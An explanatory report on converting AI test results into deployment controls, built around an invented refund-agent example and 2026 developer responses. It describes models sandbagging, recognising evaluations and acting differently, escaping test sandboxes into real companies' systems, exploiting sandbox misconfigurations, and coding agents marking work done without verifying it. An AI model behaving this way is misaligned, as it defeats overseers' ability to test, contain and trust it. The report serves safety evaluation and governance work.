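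A developer can let uncertainty count against release even when nobody can calculate a bound. In September 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in its cybersecurity tests. A rule based only on the best estimate would not account for this kind of uncertainty.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

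Many published scores come from a single try at each task, so they measure how often a model succeeds on average but not whether it can do the same task reliably. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in the front of a picture aren't steaming. The questions came in families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models got 96% to 98% right. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variants in a family, they averaged 85.8%. All five scored 100% when one success in four tries was enough, so they could solve these tasks but did not always do so.

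Part of the drop comes from multiplying probabilities. If a model answers correctly 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time.

These figures probably make the models look worse than they would in the shop. Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four tries. Errors in visual perception also accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and a text-based support desk needs little visual perception. However, each exam question requires a single answer without tools, while a refund case takes several steps, and the agent can go wrong at any of them.

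The right measure depends on what the policy is meant to prevent. An attacker who fails can try again, so a test for dangerous capabilities should count a task as solved if the model solves it once in many tries. For the shop, one forbidden refund is a failure even if the agent would refuse the same request next time, so the shop needs to know how often the agent gets every try right.

Average scores can also be steady when individual results vary. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) compared test runs with three random seeds, the starting numbers that determine a run's random choices. Models' overall scores were almost perfectly correlated between seeds (0.98 or higher), but only 79% of individual runs received the same verdict under all three. Such runs can therefore rank models reliably even though about a fifth of the individual verdicts vary with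 the seed. A rule that acts on individual cases, such as one that compares an old and a new model case by case, needs several runs of each case.

### Reusing a developer's score

A developer's published score describes the model in the harness the developer chose. V3AST-Bench showed how far the harness can change the amount of harm a model does, and Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *EvoX* that it also affects how often a model succeeds. They ran six models in six harnesses on tasks from five benchmarks. They applied common rules to external conditions such as output limits and network access, but let each harness keep its own instructions, tools and ways of recovering from errors.

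Averaged over all the models, the leading harnesses were almost level. EvoX, which the researchers built, succeeded on 56.2% of the 691 combinations of task and model that they could compare, and a harness called Pi succeeded on 55.9%, a difference of about two combinations. Results for individual models varied much more. EvoX scored 10.7 points above the average of the other five harnesses with GLM-5.3, and 7.9 points above with Kimi K3. Claude Code did best with Anthropic's Opus 5, and Codex with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Zhang and colleagues have an interest in EvoX's success, so the results that favour its rivals are easier to believe.

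One likely cause is that EvoX repairs some badly formed tool calls before running them, so a model that often gets the format wrong completes more tasks. In the shop, the same repair could let through a forbidden refund that would otherwise have failed because the call was badly formed.

Safeguards also change scores. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) points to a 5.1-point gap between Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in Anthropic's published results on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. The two models have identical weights, but Fable scored lower because its cyber safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to cyberattacks. Anthropic limits direct access to Mythos to vetted users, so a business that read the Mythos score and bought Fable would slightly overestimate the performance it would get.

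Bad results carry over to a new harness better than good ones. If a developer gets a model to do something dangerous, the model is capable of it, and a deployer should assume that some other harness could bring out the same behaviour. A clean result in the developer's harness is much weaker evidence of how the model will behave in the deployer's. The shop can therefore use published scores to decide which models are worth testing and what to worry about, but it shouldn't count them towards its own threshold. Even comparing two published scores requires care, because El Filali and Bedar point out that prompt format and model settings are part of what a test measures.

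### Under-elicitation and safety margins

A test under-elicits when it fails to draw out something the model can do. The instructions may be vague, a tool may be missing or broken, the time may be too short, or the model may refuse. The model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Extra trials don't fix any of these problems, because even three thousand runs with a poor prompt give a tight bound only on how the model performs with that prompt.

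Anthropic's test of whether Claude Mythos 5.2 could stand in for scarce weapons experts shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge whether a result is strong enough to act on. Participants had 16 hours to work with the model on a scenario about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for those made with Claude Opus 5.5. But no submission had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the threshold.

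The teams also reported serious practical problems, caused partly by the product and its tools, so a better set-up might have produced better results. The model's errors of judgement, such as overrating the novelty of small variations on existing work, would be harder to blame on the set-up. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but objected that the company had not made clear what higher number would have met the threshold. Without that number, outsiders can't tell how close the result of 15 days came to the threshold.

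Tests of what a model tends to do have the same weakness. Anthropic warns that its audits may find less misbehaviour in one model than in another partly because its researchers never found the version of the scenario most likely to provoke that model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that its models might have stronger hidden capabilities than the company believes.

The usual protection is a safety margin like the one in Google's alert thresholds. Suppose a score of 60% on some test would indicate a dangerous capability, and better prompts and tools could raise a model's score by 15 points. The developer should then act once the model scores 45%.

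The developer can partly measure how wide the margin has to be by giving a second team more time and better tools and seeing how far the score rises. In the comparison of harnesses, GLM-5.3 gained about ten points from a change of harness, so a margin of five points would be too narrow for a model like it. But a wider margin also restricts more models that would have been safe without restrictions.

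The shop's support staff can do a modest version of this in an afternoon. They know which stories customers tell, and they can try to talk the agent into a forbidden refund. The shop should then add the most successful attempts to its trials, so its threshold applies to the hardest cases anyone has found.

### When the model recognises the test

All these calculations assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test, can break that assumption, and it has become common in the strongest models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5, all earlier models. An investigator with tools for reading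 the model's internal states reviewed each transcript, and a judge then scored it from 1 to 10. The percentages are the shares of transcripts that scored 6 or more.

The rate for refund cases could be much lower, because a request to return a pair of shoes looks far less like a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, an outside summary of Anthropic's findings on the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, notes that the clear cases in the model's written reasoning came mainly from extreme scenarios, such as one where a misaligned AI had stolen the model, or from scenarios that hinted at a test.

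Developers usually measure awareness by having another model search the written reasoning for remarks about being in a test. This can mislead, because the number of remarks can rise for other reasons. Mythos Preview made about 30% more of them than Claude Opus 4.6, but Anthropic attributed the rise mostly to the model refusing more often and phrasing its refusals differently. A model can also recognise a test without writing anything about it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six open-weight models and found a mismatch between what they represented internally and what they wrote. In the one model family where the paper compared stages of training, some awareness was present even before fine-tuning, so developers may not be able to avoid it just by changing how they fine-tune.

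Evidence on how awareness of being tested affects a model's behaviour is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews several experiments in which researchers added remarks about a test to a model's reasoning or removed them. Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that this changed how often models took covert actions, while Knecht and colleagues (2026) found that it had at most a small effect on the answers of open-weight models. These results may not conflict, because the experiments measured different behaviours in different models. Both experiments also changed only the written reasoning, so the models may still have recognised the test without writing it down.

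When awareness of being tested does affect a model's behaviour, it often goes with safer behaviour, which makes test results look too good. But believing that it is in a test could also make a model behave less safely. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained access to real companies' systems during exercises, after being told that they were in a simulation with no internet connection. A model that mistakes real systems for a simulation may do damage that it would otherwise avoid.

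This is why cheema objects that Anthropic reports how often awareness occurs but says little about how, or how much, it changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour. The 43% figure is no cause for alarm if the model would have acted the same way without that awareness, but if awareness prevented most of the misbehaviour, the audit is much weaker evidence of safety in use.

A developer can look for the answer by suppressing the model's internal signs of awareness and running the test again. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) describes experiments of this kind, including some with "honeypot" scenarios, which tempt the model to misbehave. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an encouraging result by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently in tests and then adjusted its internal activity until it behaved in a test as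 it did with real users. Their model's difference was known and deliberately trained, so an ordinary model may be harder to correct. The method also requires access to the model's internals. The shop doesn't have that access, so it can only make its trials harder to recognise as tests, for example by basing them on finished cases with the names changed.

Sometimes a test becomes too doubtful to use. The same paper mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

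A test that the model may have recognised is still useful, but its failures should count for more than its clean runs. A forbidden refund in a trial shows that the agent will pay one under at least some conditions, and if awareness of being tested makes the agent more careful, the rate with real customers will be higher. If the agent recognised 43% of 300 clean trials as tests, and those trials reveal nothing about its behaviour in use, only 171 runs are informative, and the upper bound on the rate of forbidden refunds rises from 1% to about 1.8%. A cautious rule would let such a test tighten a control but never loosen one without other evidence, such as a period of real use with staff still approving each refund.

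Evaluation awareness can't affect a test that leaves the model out, such as the engineer's forbidden payment sent straight to the refund tool.

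## How does a result become a setting in the deployment harness?

If the agent makes six errors in 600 runs, the shop could take the refund tool away, lower the refund limit, have staff approve each payment, or change nothing. The shop can't choose from the error count alone, because the choice depends mostly on how much harm a single error does and whether software can recognise the error before it happens. Each kind of control in a deployment harness suits a different kind of finding.

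### What the agent can reach

Removing a tool is the least selective control and usually the most dependable. An agent without an email tool can't send an email, whatever a customer writes to it. Removal also blocks the tool's useful functions, so it suits failures that the organisation won't accept even once, or tools that the agent misuses and hardly needs.

Narrowing a permission keeps the tool but limits what the agent can do with it. This suits an agent that needs the tool and goes wrong with only some of the data or actions it can reach. The shop could let its agent read orders but not edit them, or open only the record of the customer who has logged in. In the second case the harness should take the customer number from the login, because if the agent supplies the number, it could still open the wrong customer's record.

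Permissions of this sort usually don't depend on what the agent has already done. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to read a database and send email outside the company. Each permission is harmless alone, but together they let the agent leak confidential data. If a test reveals a harmful combination, the organisation therefore needs a rule about sequences of actions, unless it can do without one of the tools.

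If tests show that an agent contacts systems outside its task or could send data out, the appropriate control is to cut its network access. If they show that it runs harmful or careless code, the appropriate control is to run its code in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment that contains any damage. This isolation is especially useful when nobody can list the dangerous commands in advance. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes using both controls for cybersecurity evaluations. By default, the sandbox may connect only to the interface through which software calls the model, and the keys to that interface stay outside the sandbox. Coding agents usually need a sandbox, but support agents that run no code have little need for one.

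### How much the agent can do

Caps can limit the size of a refund, the number of refunds in a day, the steps an agent takes on a case or the money it spends on computing. They suit an agent that is usually right but whose errors could be large or add up. A cap limits the losses from errors without making the agent more accurate. With a limit of $50 per refund and 20 refunds an hour, even an agent that gets every case wrong loses the shop at most $1,000 an hour.

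*A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) points out that spending can exceed a cap when an agent hands work to other agents. If an agent with $200 left gives two helpers a limit of $200 each, they can spend $400 between them. The software has to reserve each helper's share of the remaining $200 before that helper starts.

Caps can also waste money by ending a run before the agent has saved any work. In a test by Tripathi and colleagues, 44 runs used up their budget under an ordinary spending cap, and 18 of them left no saved output. The researchers' software prompted agents to save a draft or checkpoint once they had spent a set share of the budget, and all 44 runs that used up their budget under it left one. The test didn't fully check whether the saved work was any good.

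Filters check the text that goes into or comes out of the model, and can block or change it. An input filter is suitable when a test finds that hostile text in a support ticket can redirect the agent. An output filter is suitable when the agent discloses information it shouldn't, like the refund agent that cited internal notes about a customer. Filters work only where the harm shows in the text itself. A filter can detect a card number in an email, but it can't detect from the email alone that the agent copied the sales figures from a confidential file.

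Monitoring covers behaviour that develops over several steps or that a fixed rule can't capture. To act as a control, a monitor must be able to stop the run. Anthropic built one that looks for a model aggressively probing its test environment, trying to escape it or unexpectedly gaining internet access. It blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A monitor that reads the logs afterwards can only report what happened. Kaptein and colleagues treat log review as a fallback for companies that use an outside agent service, which may share its logs but offer no way to interrupt the agent.

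Human approval suits errors that take judgement to recognise, if there are few enough cases for people to read properly. Its strength is harder to know than that of any other control, because it depends on the reviewers as well as the software.

### Who gets the model

Some test results reveal abilities that are useful or dangerous depending on the user. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic's Mythos needed 31 minutes to write an exploit (working attack code) for an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows. A security team could use that ability to test its own systems, and a criminal could use it to break into someone else's. A spending cap would restrict both, so the developer has to decide who gets the ability.

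Anthropic does this with two forms of one model. In June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5, the more restricted form, for general use and Claude Mythos 5, the less restricted form, for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. When a Fable user asks about certain topics, the software passes the prompt to Opus 4.8, a less capable model, according to Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model*. Anthropic said this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

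Anthropic first released Mythos 5 through Project Glasswing, a programme it runs with the US government, with wider access for vetted users to follow. When it released version 5.1 in September, Anthropic still limited Mythos to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). OpenAI similarly gives unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted security researchers and to government and corporate partners.

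Vetting identifies the users, but a trusted user can still run the model carelessly. A partner who receives Mythos without its cyber safeguards has to rely more on its own harness, and Anthropic is writing practices for such partners. Safeguards can also create problems for ordinary customers. The trade publication VKTR reported that Anthropic would keep all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, to detect attacks spread over several requests and to reduce false alarms. Anthropic said it wouldn't train on the data, but a bank or hospital with strict rules on records may still have to turn the model down.

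The shop can limit access in a simpler way, by opening the new agent to a twentieth of its customers first.

### The refund agent, worked through

The shop lets a type of refund run automatically only if the 95% upper bound on the agent's error rate is below 1%. An error is any payment that the refund policy forbids. Before testing, the shop sets the boundary between small and large refunds at $50, and staff continue to handle anything over $200. To protect privacy, the shop also takes away any tool that the agent uses even once to open another customer's record.

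All the figures in this table are invented.

| Test | Result | 95% upper bound | What the rule requires | New setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record access, 300 runs | The agent opened another customer's record once | Not needed | Removal after any such reading | No lookup tool; the harness loads the record of the customer who has logged in |
| Refunds up to $50, 600 runs | 0 errors | About 0.5% | Automatic payment, since the bound is below 1% | The agent pays |
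| Refunds over $50 and up to $200, 600 runs | 6 errors | About 2% | Approval, since the bound is not below 1% | Staff approve each refund |

The shop tests record access first because removing a tool changes the agent, and the shop would then have to repeat any refund trials it had already run. The privacy rule needs no upper bound, since a single case of the agent reading another customer's record proves that it can, and the shop can't make that person's data private again. Removing the tool also loses little, because the agent never needed to search other customers' records.

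For large refunds, the shop can instead require staff approval. The agent gets most of these cases right, so the shop would lose a useful service if it took the refund tool away. Suppose all six errors involved damaged goods, where the agent accepted a weak story about how the damage happened. No database field settles such a case, so a simple rule can't catch the error, but an experienced member of staff often can. At 50 large refunds a day and three minutes each, approval takes two and a half hours of staff time a day.

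For small refunds, the bound of 0.5% allows for two wrong payments in 400 cases a day, a loss of at most $100. The shop might accept that loss and still set a daily cap, in case the agent does worse with real customers than it did in the trials.

The shop has to fix the refund categories before the test, just as it fixes the threshold. Otherwise, someone who wanted to launch without approvals could combine the two refund tests. That would give six errors in 1,200 runs and an upper bound just under 1%, so large refunds would pass, even though the clean results on small refunds provide little evidence about whether the agent can judge a $180 claim for a broken lamp. On the large refunds alone, the agent could have made one error in 600 runs and passed, but two would have put the bound slightly above 1%.

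### Writing the rule as code

A setting that somebody changes by hand in an admin panel is easy to change back, and a month later nobody may remember why it was there. Policy as code means writing the rule in a form that software checks before each action, and keeping every version of it. An invented version of the shop's rule might read:

```
refund rule, version 14
in force from 1 December 2026
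evidence: small refunds, 0 errors in 600 runs
          large refunds, 6 errors in 600 runs

block if the order belongs to another customer
block if the shop has already refunded the order
block if the purchase is more than 30 days old
block if the amount is over $200
ask staff if the amount is over $50
otherwise pay
if this check fails to run, block
```

The first three lines of the rule itself block several kinds of forbidden refund without relying on the agent, because the harness can check those conditions in the shop's database. The evidence lines link the setting to the test behind it, so anyone who wants to raise the $50 limit can see what result they would have to beat.

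For every proposed payment, the software logs the facts it used, its decision and the version of the rule in force. If a customer complains in March about a refund from December, staff can apply version 14 of the rule, which was in force then, to the same facts and should get the same decision. Kaptein and colleagues require this repeatability. They don't let a language model act as the rule because it might judge the same payment differently the second time. The harness can still consult a model and give its verdict to the fixed rule as one more fact.

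The check also has to stand between the agent and the payment system. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which the agent never holds the payment credentials. Separate software holds them and uses them only after the check has allowed the action.

A rule in code can also depend on earlier steps. The shop could block any refund on an order that the agent has edited during the same conversation, even though it allows each action on its own.

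Most rules of this kind give a yes or a no, but some signals are only grounds for suspicion. For those, Kaptein and colleagues have each rule return a number π between 0 and 1, the estimated chance that the proposed action violates that rule. They combine the numbers like this:

v = 1 − ∏(1 − π)

The symbol ∏ means that the terms after it are multiplied together. Each 1 − π is the chance that the action complies with one rule, the product is the chance that it complies with them all, and v is the chance that it breaks at least one.

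Suppose a customer asks for a $45 refund. The account is new (π = 0.10), this is the third refund this year (0.20), and the delivery address changed today (0.15). Then v = 1 − 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.388. If the shop sends every request with v above 0.3 to staff, this one goes to staff, even though no single rule returned more than 0.2. A rule returns 1 when a violation is certain, which makes v equal to 1 whatever the other rules return.

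The multiplication is only correct if the rules are independent, and they often aren't. Someone who has just moved house may have both a new account and a new address. The true chance in the example could be anywhere from 20% to 45%, depending on how much the three rules overlap. The score also rises as the organisation adds rules. Ten rules that each return 0.05 give v = 0.40. Kaptein and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem, because many low scores can together block an action that no single rule would block.

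A more basic problem is that nobody yet has enough labelled cases to turn the scores into measured probabilities. Kaptein and colleagues report no experiments, and the policy engine their company, Kyvvu, is developing treats the scores as severity ratings for this reason. A team that is just starting would do better with yes-or-no rules and a few scores.

Their advice on introducing a rule doesn't depend on the formula. The software should first run the new rule in flag-only mode, logging what the rule would have done without acting on it. If the shop's score flags 60 small refunds a day and staff find nothing wrong with 58 of them, the threshold of 0.3 is too low. A flag-only trial works well for refining a control, but if the rule is meant to stop a known failure, the shop can't let that failure continue for two weeks. It can keep requiring staff approval for every refund during the trial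 and log how many of those refunds the new rule would have let through.

### From a failed case to a new rule

Tests will keep finding failures that the current rules allow. Tripathi and colleagues propose that each failure should lead to a stricter rule and a permanent test. If an agent makes a tool call that the software should have stopped, the team raises the security level required for that tool and adds human approval. The team also adds the failed call to the cases it reruns after every change.

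The paper describes this loop and sketches it in code but reports no measurements of it, so it is unknown whether the repairs prevent later failures. Tripathi and colleagues did measure the software that would apply the rules. It allows an action only if separate checks on the user's role, the agent's tools, the data, the budget and any required approval all pass. When two policies apply, it uses the stricter setting from either one. If one policy sets a budget of $500 and another $200, the agent gets $200, and any approval that either policy requires is still required.

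The researchers compared this software with a common arrangement that checks only the user's role and a list of permitted tools. The workload had 612 runs containing 1,936 actions.

| Measure | Role and tool list | All checks combined |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions stopped or held | 565 of 842 (67.1%) | 798 of 842 (94.8%) |
| Safe actions stopped or held | 23 of 1,094 (2.1%) | 46 of 1,094 (4.2%) |
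| Tasks completed | 90.7% | 86.9% |
| Actions with a complete log entry | 71.9% | 98.6% |
| Median delay per check | 38 ms | 71 ms |

Of the 798 unsafe actions counted as "stopped or held", the software refused 619, sent 121 to a person for approval and redirected 58 so that the agent would save its work. A careless reviewer could still have approved some of the 121.

The software did worst on attempts to get out of a sandbox or onto a network, where it intervened in only 34 of 43 cases because it misjudged what some commands would do. In many of the other misses, it also applied sound rules to false information, such as a document with the wrong sensitivity label or an out-of-date description of a service. An organisation that copies this approach should therefore spend a good part of its effort on accurate labels. In the shop, a rule about the age of a purchase can give the wrong result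 if the purchase date in the database is wrong.

The researchers built the workload themselves and counted an action as unsafe if it broke one of their own rules. The results show that the software usually applies its rules, but they can't show that the rules cover every harm. The comparison also favored the combined checks, because much of the workload depended on budgets, data labels and approvals, which the simpler arrangement doesn't check.

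The repair loop adds or tightens a rule each time something fails, but it never loosens one. After a few years, the shop could have dozens of restrictions written to prevent mistakes made by models it no longer uses. The evidence lines in the code help because they show which restrictions the team can retest and perhaps drop.

### When a person has to approve

An approval can become invalid before the software acts on it. Bhadane and colleagues describe an insurance agent that may approve claims below $5,000 without senior review. It approves a claim for $4,800, but a revised estimate raises the loss to $7,200 before the payment goes out. The larger claim needs a senior reviewer, but the system still has an approval on file that looks valid.

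Their software stores the facts behind each approval and cancels the approval if one of those facts changes. It checks the facts again immediately before the payment. Even if the estimate went back to $4,800, the old approval would stay cancelled and the claim would need a new decision. The shop has the same problem when staff approve a refund in the morning and a colleague sends the customer a replacement at noon.

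Bhadane and colleagues tried this on 42 cases that they wrote by hand, 27 with a failure and 15 without. A program replayed the events of each case in order, with scripted proposals in place of a live agent. Of 23 actions that should not have gone ahead, 15 took effect when the system checked each approval only once. With the new software, one took effect, because the facts changed after the payment had gone out. The new software sent 14 of 43 proposed actions to a person, up from five. It also needlessly held up one of the 15 cases without a failure, after an amount changed but stayed within the same limit.

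The comparison shows little about how much better this design is than a good alternative. The researchers deliberately gave the rival system no way to recheck an approval, so it was bound to miss these cases. They acknowledge that an ordinary check of the $5,000 limit at the moment of payment would also have caught the insurance claim. Two of the four authors are from Runctrl, a company that shares its name with the method. The cases are still a convincing reason to check at the moment of payment, whichever software does it.

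The team has to choose carefully which facts to watch. In five further cases, each with 10 to 20 irrelevant events, a version that cancelled approvals after any change ran 74 extra checks and cancelled five approvals needlessly. The version that watched only relevant facts ran no extra checks and cancelled no approvals needlessly. But if the team forgets to list a relevant fact, an outdated approval stays in force.

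How well approval works also depends on how good the reviewers are. In *READY or Not*, a Scale AI study, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that an organisation should test the agent together with its oversight, because it will use them together. They ran 16 agents on 750 clinical audits. In each audit, the agent read a patient's record, answered a question such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury after a scan, and stated how confident it was. Answers above a confidence threshold would go through automatically, and a clinician would review the rest.

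The researchers used half of the cases to choose a threshold for each agent, with a margin of five points for safety. They then froze it and used the other half to check whether the agent and reviewers together got at least 76% of audits right. The share of correct results is

R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

where c is the share of answers accepted automatically, a is the agent's accuracy on those answers, and h is the share of reviewed cases that people get right. For Anthropic's Sonnet 5, these come to about 0.704 × 0.84 + 0.296 × 0.90, or 86%.

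Working alone, Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate, at 72.5% and 72.8%. But to meet the target, Sonnet 5 needed people to review 29.6% of its audits, while GPT-5.4 needed 39.2%, about a third more. Sonnet 5 needed less review because its stated confidence was a better guide to which of its answers were wrong, which a buyer could not have known from accuracy alone.

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 needed the least review, at 10.9%, and its measured result of 76.2% cleared the target. It still failed because the lower bound on that result, 72.5%, was below the target. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed in practice because it met the target only by sending every audit to a clinician. It used only five different confidence values, which left no workable threshold.

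No clinician took part in these reviews. Chatrath and colleagues assumed reviewers would get 90% of cases right and calculated how far that figure could fall before each arrangement missed the target. For Sonnet 5 it could fall to 67.7%, but for GPT-5.4 only to 80.5%. The study also covers only one kind of work and one kind of oversight, in which a person sees only the finished answer. So the method is more useful to the shop than the percentages.

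The shop can apply the same reasoning to its large refunds. The upper bound on the agent's error rate is 2%. If staff catch nine in ten wrong payments, at most about 0.2% of cases end in a wrong payment. If they catch only half, up to 1% do, which exceeds the shop's limit. The shop can estimate how many staff catch by slipping invented bad refunds into the approval queue and counting how many of them staff reject.

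### Testing the control, and what it costs

The shop's test has to show that the new refund rule blocks what it should, lets legitimate refunds through, and blocks everything if the checking software goes down. Kaptein and colleagues consider blocking everything during a fault the only acceptable default where regulation requires the control. The opposite default would let every payment through, probably without anyone noticing.

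A fixed rule always produces the same result for the same inputs, so a few dozen well-chosen cases, including amounts of exactly $50 and $200, can test it thoroughly. Model-based filters and monitors sometimes make mistakes, as do people, so testing them requires enough trials to put a bound on how often they miss.

Sandboxes need testing too, because the people who set them up can miss mistakes. Anthropic asks outside evaluators who work with its less restricted models to check the network settings before every evaluation. Before the runs begin, they should also have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and try to get out, under close supervision and with no internet connection. When Anthropic reviewed records of its own recent evaluations, it found various incorrect sandbox settings that models had exploited, though none of this compromised an outside system.

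A team that has a coding agent install the control should be especially careful when the agent reports that the work is done. *Soei* (Khan and Kumar, 2026) examined 45 real coding-agent sessions. The agents marked 322 to-do items as complete after editing files, and in 186 cases nothing had verified the work between the edit and the mark. The study also found strings that looked like passwords or access keys in the raw logs of 16 sessions. Policy as code needs a log of every decision, but the log should hold references to sensitive data instead of copies, and few people should be able to open it.

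Delay is usually the smallest drawback of running the checks. In the test by Tripathi and colleagues, the combined checks added 33 milliseconds to a typical action, too little for a customer waiting for a refund to notice. But approval by a person can add hours or a whole weekend.

Blocked work is a bigger drawback. With the drop in completed tasks from 90.7% to 86.9%, about four more tasks in every hundred went unfinished. The software also intervened needlessly on 4.2% of safe actions, in a workload where 43% of all actions were unsafe. Real work contains far fewer unsafe actions, so a larger share of interventions would be needless. If one action in 100 were unsafe, the software would stop or hold about 95 unsafe actions and 416 safe ones in every 10,000, so about four out of five interventions would be false alarms.

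Those false alarms lead to careless approvals. A reviewer who has found nothing wrong in the last 40 refunds is likely to read the next one quickly, and Kaptein and colleagues warn that a person facing a wall of text under time pressure may become a rubber stamp. At Anthropic, human reviewers similarly dismissed some of the flags that automated monitors had raised on flawed training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

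Adding approvals can therefore make approval weaker. If staff start to miss the invented bad refunds in their queue, the shop should first look for cases that a fixed rule could decide, so that staff have fewer refunds to read and more time for each.

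## What did OpenAI and Anthropic change after the test results of 2026?

A test of hacking ability can do real damage, unlike the shop's trials, where the customers are imaginary and a forbidden refund moves no money. A model that is good at hacking may attack something outside the test. In July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, each reported or discovered that this had happened in their own cybersecurity evaluations. In early August, OpenAI's tests also put its Astra model near the Critical threshold for cyber capability.

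OpenAI had a rule for a model that scored too high, but neither its framework nor Anthropic's contained much guidance on tests that went wrong. Both companies therefore had to improvise most of their response.

### OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment during a cyber evaluation and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI later tested its product safeguards against the incident and concluded that they would have prevented it, but those safeguards were not in place during the evaluation.

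Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on any job that could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It soon restored a more restricted way to run code, then decided job by job what could resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on the newest models it planned to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for good results. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August.

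The incident also exposed a gap in monitoring. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on its staff's use of frontier models and on frontier reinforcement-learning runs, which it considered the riskiest work because they combined strong models with tools and sensitive systems. It did not monitor all other training runs and uses of trained models that involved tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations with tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. The new rule specifically added evaluations, so some of them were probably unmonitored before.

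That was a reasonable way to allocate limited monitoring as long as testing a model seemed less dangerous than deploying it. But in a cyber evaluation, testers repeatedly ask a model, often one without the safeguards in customers' versions, to attack something.

### Astra reaches the Critical threshold

Test scores and expert assessments led OpenAI to announce on 7 August that it could not rule out a Critical level for Astra, which had no part in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI had rated Sol at High.

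The framework called for safeguards during development at that level but left the choice of safeguards to OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the framework. OpenAI began moving work on Astra into isolated environments with restricted access to networks and tools, added encryption and other protections for the model's weights, and paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. It also offered security recommendations to the outside organisations that would run the riskier tests.

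From 7 August, OpenAI required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, including during training, evaluation and ordinary internal use. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, although the figure varies widely between jobs. Because OpenAI charges for computing and never has enough of it, it probably would not use this much extra just for show.

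On 18 August, OpenAI also said that its monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. As under the "cannot rule out" rule, OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

A significant number of OpenAI's jobs were still paused on 18 August because they hadn't moved to the more secure environments. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research first. That order makes sense because a developer that stops everything also stops the research it needs to determine when it can safely continue.

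### The conditions for releasing Astra

On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can write attacks on known software flaws. OpenAI thought Astra's training data might have included some of those flaws, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra far outperformed Sol on that test too. In expert-led assessments, Astra also found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and produced working attacks on both.

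OpenAI then had to show that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It considered the risk that an attacker would use Astra and the risk that the model would take an unauthorised action by itself. To guard against attackers, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more often, made it stricter with high-risk accounts, and initially limited its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. To guard against unauthorised actions by the model, it added alignment training and a monitor that can stop a customer's task. In ChatGPT and Codex, the customer may then be able to review the action and continue, but if software calls the model directly, the task ends.

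OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, mentions a new check before internal use, in which an alignment evaluation can block a model from going to staff. If the check works as described, OpenAI will be applying to internal use the kind of check that developers normally reserve for release.

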